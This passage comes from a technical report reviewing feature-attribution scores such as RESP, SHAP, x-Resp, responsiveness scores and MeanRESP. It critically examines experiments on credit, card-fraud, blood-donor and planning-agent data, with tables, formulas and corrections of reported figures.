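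The longer version of the paper also compares the features that exact SHAP and KernelSHAP rank first. KernelSHAP is the approximation that Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP. It runs the classifier on many altered copies of the entity and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The two methods calculate different quantities, so the comparison is not a test of KernelSHAP's accuracy.

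Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, in which the known features affect the likely values of the unknown ones. To simplify the computation, they allowed features to be treated as independent, and KernelSHAP does this by default. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that this "may give very wrong explanations", even for a simple linear model. The software paper *shapr* (2025) calls the values computed under independence marginal Shapley values and the others conditional Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only if the features are independent.

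KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent, but credit features are not, since several of them describe the same late payments. KernelSHAP may therefore differ from the exact scores because of this assumption and not because it approximates them poorly. The assumption also makes KernelSHAP the fairer comparison for RESP, because the product distribution treats features as independent too. However, the overlap figures in the table above use exact SHAP.

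### Card fraud and the number of buckets

The second dataset, from the data science site Kaggle, contains 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Each has 30 numerical features. All except the time and the amount are anonymous, with names such as V4 and V14. Bertossi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a balanced sample. It flagged 846 of the 28,481 test transactions as fraud.

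A random tenth of the data should contain only about 49 frauds, so around 800 of the 846 flagged transactions must have been false alarms. A score can still explain why the classifier flagged them, but the explanations cannot show whether RESP finds the signs of actual fraud. Because the features are anonymous, nobody can judge whether V14 is a sensible reason for flagging a transaction.

Neither score works directly on these features because almost every value is unique. SHAP has no matching rows to average over, and RESP has far too many values to try. Bertossi and colleagues therefore sorted each feature's values into buckets holding equal numbers of transactions, replaced each value with its bucket's average, and varied the number of buckets.

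| | RESP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Buckets tried | 10 to 500 | 500 to 8,000; 100 did not finish in 24 hours |
| Time for all flagged transactions | under 4 minutes at 10; about 11 hours at 500 | 17 minutes at 8,000; over 16 hours at 500 |
| Features ranked first | almost unchanged | more evenly spread as buckets increase |

RESP slows down with more buckets because it has more values to try, especially when it needs a contingency. SHAP speeds up because fewer transactions share a bucket, so the search can stop sooner.

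That also explains why SHAP's results deteriorate. Suppose the buckets are so small that every transaction is alone in its bucket for every feature. Revealing any one feature then identifies the transaction and its label, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Each of the 30 features comes first equally often, so they all get the same score, including any that the classifier ignores. With 8,000 buckets, the test set has between three and four transactions per bucket, which is close to this extreme.

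*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) had already shown that SHAP with conditional expectations is highly sensitive to sparse data. In a simulation in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), a feature the model did not use got as much credit under the empirical distribution as the two it did use.

The paper's best-supported claim is that RESP is robust to the number of buckets. This is also expected for the classifier used, a logistic regression, where changing one feature flips the label once the value passes a threshold. COUNTER is therefore the share of transactions beyond that threshold. Buckets of equal size estimate this share to within about one bucket, or 10 percentage points with 10 buckets and 0.2 points with 500. The experiment did not test a classifier that reacts to narrow ranges of values, which coarse buckets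 could miss.

The result also concerns how often each feature came first over all 846 transactions, and those counts could stay stable while individual explanations changed. It is weaker still as a comparison with SHAP, because 500 buckets was the only setting at which both scores were run. RESP was never tried with the very small buckets that caused problems for SHAP.

At 500 buckets, both scores often ranked V4 and V14 first. V17 was the third most common top feature under SHAP but rarely came first under RESP. RESP's top feature was among SHAP's top four for 75.4% of transactions, and SHAP's top feature was among RESP's top four for 67.4%. A feature picked at random from the 30 would be in a given top four 13% of the time.

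The two versions of the paper give different figures for the overlap of the full lists. According to the workshop paper, the lists share two or more features for 85% of transactions, with a Jaccard coefficient of "only 0.22". These figures can't both be right, because two lists of four features that share two have a coefficient of 0.33, so the average would have to be at least 0.28. According to the appendix of the longer version, the lists share one or two features for 84% of transactions and none for 10.5%. These figures are almost certainly the correct ones, since they allow an average anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.33, which is consistent with the reported 0.22.

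### "Similar or better quality"

Bertossi and colleagues conclude that RESP "can provide similar or better quality" than the other explanations, though they repeat that no benchmark for explanations exists. They base "similar" on the moderate overlap between RESP and the white box, and "better" on applicants for whom the two disagree, such as the one with the external risk estimate of 61.

These two arguments do not fit together well. If the white box is a standard of quality, a disagreement with it counts against RESP, but if the white box is wrong where the two disagree, RESP's larger overlap with it is no reason to prefer RESP to SHAP. The disagreement may not be an error by either method, because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues list the factors that contribute most to the predicted risk, while RESP looks for a change that would alter the label. A feature can add a lot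 to someone's predicted risk without being enough to change the decision.

Bertossi and colleagues also used different distributions for RESP and SHAP, so their experiments cannot show how much of the difference between the two scores comes from the distributions. They acknowledge that they tested SHAP only on the empirical distribution and call for tests on richer ones.

The researchers who designed RESP also report finding its results on real data "quite natural to interpret". No loan applicants, bank staff or fraud analysts took part, so the experiments don't show whether anyone else would find a RESP explanation clearer or more useful than a SHAP one.

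Bertossi later described the results more modestly. In the July 2020 survey, Bertossi wrote that COUNTER gives "reasonable and intuitive results" and behaves well in experimental comparisons with other scores. By 2023, Bertossi mentioned only that the scores had been compared on the same financial data, without ranking them.

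## 2020 to 2026: revisions, independent tests and uses

Within weeks of proposing RESP, Bertossi (2020) introduced a simpler score, x-Resp, in *An ASP-Based Approach to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*. x-Resp uses responsibility without the expected value, so it doesn't require a model of the population.

### x-Resp and answer-set programs

x-Resp starts from sets of features that can flip the label by changing together. Such a set is minimal if no smaller part of it can flip the label, whatever new values the features take. A feature's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains it, or 0 if there is none. In the tennis example, high humidity flips the label alone, and so does rain combined with strong wind. Humidity therefore scores 1, while outlook and wind score 1/2 each.

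This definition can disagree with the one based on contingency sets. In Lackner's 4-by-4 table, changing B alone can flip the label, so the pair of A and B is not minimal and A scores 0. The contingency-set definition, which Bertossi used for x-Resp in a 2021 survey, gives A a score of 1/2. The two definitions always agree on which features score highest, which are the ones Bertossi mainly wanted to compute.

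Bertossi computes them with answer-set programs. The author of such a program writes facts and rules instead of a procedure, and a general-purpose solver finds every solution that satisfies them. Here each solution contains a changed entity with label 0. The rules are roughly these:

1. Start with the original entity and the possible values of each feature.
2. While the label is 1, give one feature a new value.
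3. Never return to the original entity.
4. Stop when the label is 0, and list the features that differ from the original.

For the tennis example, the solver finds one solution with high humidity and another with rain and strong wind. Bertossi then adds a soft rule to minimize the number of changes, which leaves only the first solution.

Without the soft rule, counting the changes in a solution can give a wrong score. In another of Bertossi's examples, changing the second of three features is enough to flip the label. The solver also returns solutions that change the first two features or the last two. Counting changes would give the first and third features a score of 1/2, but their x-Resp is 0 because neither pair is minimal. The soft rule avoids this error, but the program then finds only the top-scoring features, not a full ranking.

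The method's main advantage is that one extra rule can add knowledge about the world. In *Declarative Approaches*, Bertossi writes a rule that forbids lowering a loan applicant's age but allows raising it, so the bank could tell the applicant to wait. In credit data where several yes-or-no features stand for the ranges of one number, another rule stops the number from falling into two ranges at once. A rule can also make one change cause another. In the moving-company example, one rule qualifies any man under 70 who weighs over 100 pounds to lift heavy loads. If a woman of that age and weight is recorded as unable to lift, changing her gender then changes that entry too.

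A user can also query the solutions, for example to check whether a top-scoring feature changes in all the smallest ones. Bertossi and Reyes (2021) continued this work in *Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification*. They remark that a value such as "Bronx in New York City" could get a high score, from which an applicant would learn that the classifier uses their address.

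Dropping the probabilities brings back the problem that RESP's expected value addressed, since a feature with a hundred values scores 1 even if only one of them flips the label. Lackner hoped to compute the other scores with plingo, a probabilistic answer-set system, but found that such systems could not yet use the probabilities in further calculations, so Lackner wrote a Python program for all the scores.

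### Lackner's tests on blood donors and German borrowers

Reinhard Pichler supervised Lackner's thesis, and Bertossi helped find the topic over several video calls. The work was therefore not fully independent of Bertossi, but it used new code and new data.

The first dataset has 748 blood donors and four features: months since the last donation, number of donations, total volume given and months since the first donation. The classifier predicts whether a person will donate again. The other two datasets describe the same 1,000 German borrowers, with 9 features in one and 20 in the other.

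| | Blood donors | Credit, 9 features | Credit, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities explained | 393 | 66 | 66 |
| COUNTER | almost always 0 | often above 0 | 0 for some features, high for others |
| RESP compared with SHAP | no faster | faster, with similar top features | SHAP ran out of memory |

The blood result arose because the classifier gave the bad label to 393 of the 400 combinations possible after Lackner grouped the values into ranges. Changing one feature can flip the label only if it produces one of the other seven combinations. Each feature has four or five ranges, so at most 28 of the 393 entities can have a non-zero COUNTER score for any one feature. RESP therefore has to search for a contingency almost every time and loses its speed advantage. This contrasts with the 2020 claim that COUNTER is non-zero in most cases, which evidently depends on how often the classifier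 gives the good label.

Many of the 400 combinations are probably also impossible. Lackner's example donor gave blood 11 times, for a total of 2,750 cubic centimetres, or 250 each time. If every donation is that size, the four ranges for volume correspond exactly to the four ranges for number of donations, and three quarters of the combinations cannot occur. RESP's search changes one of these features without the other, so it tries many entities that could not exist.

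Lackner's SHAP scores for these donors were close to 0, which Lackner attributed to their small sum. The example donor's four scores must add up to 0.0175, because the donor's label is 1 and the average label is 0.9825. But the individual scores need not be small, because positive and negative scores can cancel out. This donor's scores are about 0.01, −0.09, −0.09 and 0.19.

The credit data suit RESP better. In the 9-feature version, changing savings, the checking account or the length of the loan could flip the label for almost every borrower, and these features also had the highest average SHAP scores. Lackner concludes, from this one dataset and 66 borrowers, that RESP can give similar results with less effort.

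SHAP failed with 20 features mainly because of how the program computed it. Lackner kept the code simple so that it would be easy to understand, and it builds and stores every entity that an expected value covers. For some expected values, that meant more than 20 billion entities on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Under the empirical distribution, the program could not compute any of the scores for this dataset, although Bertossi and colleagues had computed exact SHAP scores for 30 features by using only the rows that exist in the data.

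The COUNTER function printed in the thesis has an error that affects anyone reusing the code. It returns the expected label instead of subtracting it from the entity's own label, so it would give 1 for a feature that cannot flip the label, where the thesis reports 0. The printed RESP function uses the same uncorrected value, though the plotted results must include the subtraction somewhere.

Lackner also compared different models of the population. Treating all values as equally likely gave almost the same scores as the product distribution, while the empirical distribution often gave very different ones. Lackner attributes these differences to the dataset's small size, which is consistent with the 2020 argument against using RESP with the empirical distribution.

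Lackner extended COUNTER and SHAP to sets of features, because features can matter jointly. The extended COUNTER score redraws all the features in a set together. On the 9-feature credit data, the two extended scores ranked the sets very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.94. On the blood data, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.27, because most sets tied at a COUNTER score of 0.

### Features that a person cannot change

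Lackner's main objection to these scores is that a customer who follows them may have to change their age. Removing age from the list and naming the next feature does not solve the problem, because that feature's score may still depend on a contingency set that includes age.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an example of how this happens. A lender's model approves only people who are under 60 and have savings of at least 60,000. One applicant is over 60 and has less than 60,000 saved. In the example's data, half the people have enough savings and 90 out of 160 are under 60. Under the product distribution, the applicant's age has a RESP score of 9/32 and savings 1/4, each with the other feature as its contingency. If the lender deletes age from the list, it will tell the applicant to save more, but the model rejects everyone over 60 whatever their savings.

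Fixing age before the search solves this, because age then cannot be in a contingency set either. Savings then correctly score 0. The older definitions already allow such features to be handled, though Lackner calls for new scores that can do so. In 2010, Meliou and colleagues let users declare database rows fixed, and Bertossi's rule about age does much the same for x-Resp. Deciding which features a person can change, and in which direction, remains difficult.

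Cheon and colleagues built their score around that question. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons", and lenders often choose these with SHAP or a similar method. Cheon and colleagues warn that this can produce "reasons without recourse", meaning features that the applicant cannot change or could change without altering the decision. In one of their examples, the four features with the highest SHAP scores were all of this kind. Their own method identified monthly income and having multiple credit lines, the only two features that could get the applicant the loan.

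The responsiveness score of a feature $F_i$ is the share of permitted changes to it that lead to the good label:

$$\mu_i=\Pr\big(\text{label becomes }0\;\big|\;\text{random permitted change to }F_i\big)$$

For a refused applicant, COUNTER has the same form but differs in which changes count. The next table uses Cheon and colleagues' example of an applicant aged 24 with three loans and no guarantor. The COUNTER scores were added for this report and assume that all values of a feature are equally likely.

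| Feature | Permitted new values | Values that flip the label | Responsiveness | COUNTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | yes | yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| Age | none | none | 0 | depends on the labels at other ages |

COUNTER gives loans and guarantor the same score because a random draw can return the applicant's current value. With two possible values, this happens half the time. The responsiveness score leaves out the current value, so it shows that finding a guarantor is certain to work. If there are $m$ equally likely values and the applicant can reach all of them, COUNTER equals $\mu_i(m-1)/m$.

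COUNTER also keeps every other feature fixed, while Cheon and colleagues account for how changing one feature affects others. For example, an applicant who waits for a longer account history also gets older. But their score has no contingency sets, so if every feature scores 0, either the applicant has no way to get the loan or they must change several features together. Cheon and colleagues suggest giving no explanation in the first case and, in the second, warning the applicant that changing any single feature will not help. In the second case, RESP with fixed features could also identify the other changes needed.

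A score limited to possible changes is better for advising an applicant, but not for every purpose. Cheon and colleagues note that the American notices are also meant to reveal discrimination. A score that left out gender as unchangeable would not reveal the discrimination in the case of Mary and the moving company.

### MeanRESP: explaining what a planning agent does

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) took RESP beyond classifiers to explain the actions of planning agents. For example, when a self-driving car stops behind a truck, a passenger may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, looking for a chance to overtake or having a technical problem.

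Nashed and colleagues study agents that use a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The agent uses the model to work out a policy, which gives an action for every state. To explain an action, Nashed and colleagues ask what would have to be different for the policy to choose another one.

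The cause may be a feature of the current state, as with a classifier, or it may be a reward, a probability or the value of a future state. The method finds such causes by writing the policy's calculation as a network of equations like those of Halpern and Pearl. This restores the intermediate steps that RESP leaves out, and makes the explanation white-box when it uses more than the current state. A template then turns the causes into a sentence.

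Their algorithm, MeanRESP, keeps RESP's penalty for large contingency sets but makes four changes:

- It scores sets of features as well as single features.
- It averages over all contingencies of the smallest size that works, while RESP takes the best one.
- It accepts a contingency only if every part of it, as well as the whole, leaves the outcome unchanged.
- It counts all values of a feature equally, without a model of the population.

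The averaging matters most, because it addresses RESP's tendency to select a rare but favorable contingency. The table shows the results of the exact version of the algorithm on two cases from the discussion of RESP's definition: Lackner's 4-by-4 table and the classifier that gives label 0 only at $(1, a_{100})$. All values are equally likely in both cases.

| Case | Feature | RESP | MeanRESP |
|---|---|---|---|
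| 4-by-4 table | A | 3/8 | 3/32 |
| 4-by-4 table | B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Label 0 only at $(1, a_{100})$ | first, with 2 values | 1/4 | 1/400 |
| Label 0 only at $(1, a_{100})$ | second, with 100 values | 1/200 | 1/400 |

In the 4-by-4 table, MeanRESP reverses the RESP ranking. A's score falls because only one of B's four values makes A matter. In the second case, RESP scores the first feature fifty times higher than the second, although the label flips only if both take one particular value. MeanRESP scores them equally. However, MeanRESP gives a value almost nobody has the same weight as a common one, which a bank with good data on its customers might not want.

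The exact algorithm goes through every set of features and every contingency, so Nashed and colleagues also offer a version that samples them. If the samples are spread evenly over all contingency sizes, the expected score is

$$\mathbf{E}\left[\frac{\phi(e')}{1+|\Gamma|}\,\big(\phi(e')-\phi(e'')\big)\right]$$

Here $e'$ is the entity with the contingency changes applied, and $e''$ is the entity with the scored feature changed as well. The function $\phi$ is 1 if the outcome is unchanged from the original and 0 otherwise. Without the fraction, the expression is the expected Shapley value, so Nashed and colleagues describe responsibility as a "distance-weighted Shapley value".

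The fraction's denominator gives less weight to entities that differ from the original in many features. Its numerator removes every contingency that changes the outcome by itself, including those where changing the feature would restore the original outcome. A responsibility score cannot be negative because these restoring cases are the ones that make a Shapley value negative. This form of responsibility is a Shapley value with some cases removed and the rest reweighted.

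Nashed and colleagues still consider Shapley methods unsuitable for explaining planning agents. SHAP scores one input at a time, so it does not show what happens when several inputs change together. When a neural network has learned the policy, its inputs also do not include the rewards and probabilities, so SHAP cannot identify them as reasons.

They also ran two user studies, which the 2020 work on RESP lacked. In the first, participants preferred the causal explanations to those from leading heuristic methods for planning agents by a statistically significant margin. Heuristic methods usually draw on only one part of the agent's model, such as the rewards, while the new framework can use any part. Participants may therefore have liked the wider choice of reasons more than MeanRESP's scoring, and their preference does not show that they understood the agent better. The second study used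 a self-driving car to examine whether people want different explanations depending on how much control they have. For example, a driver deciding whether to take over may need different information from a passenger.
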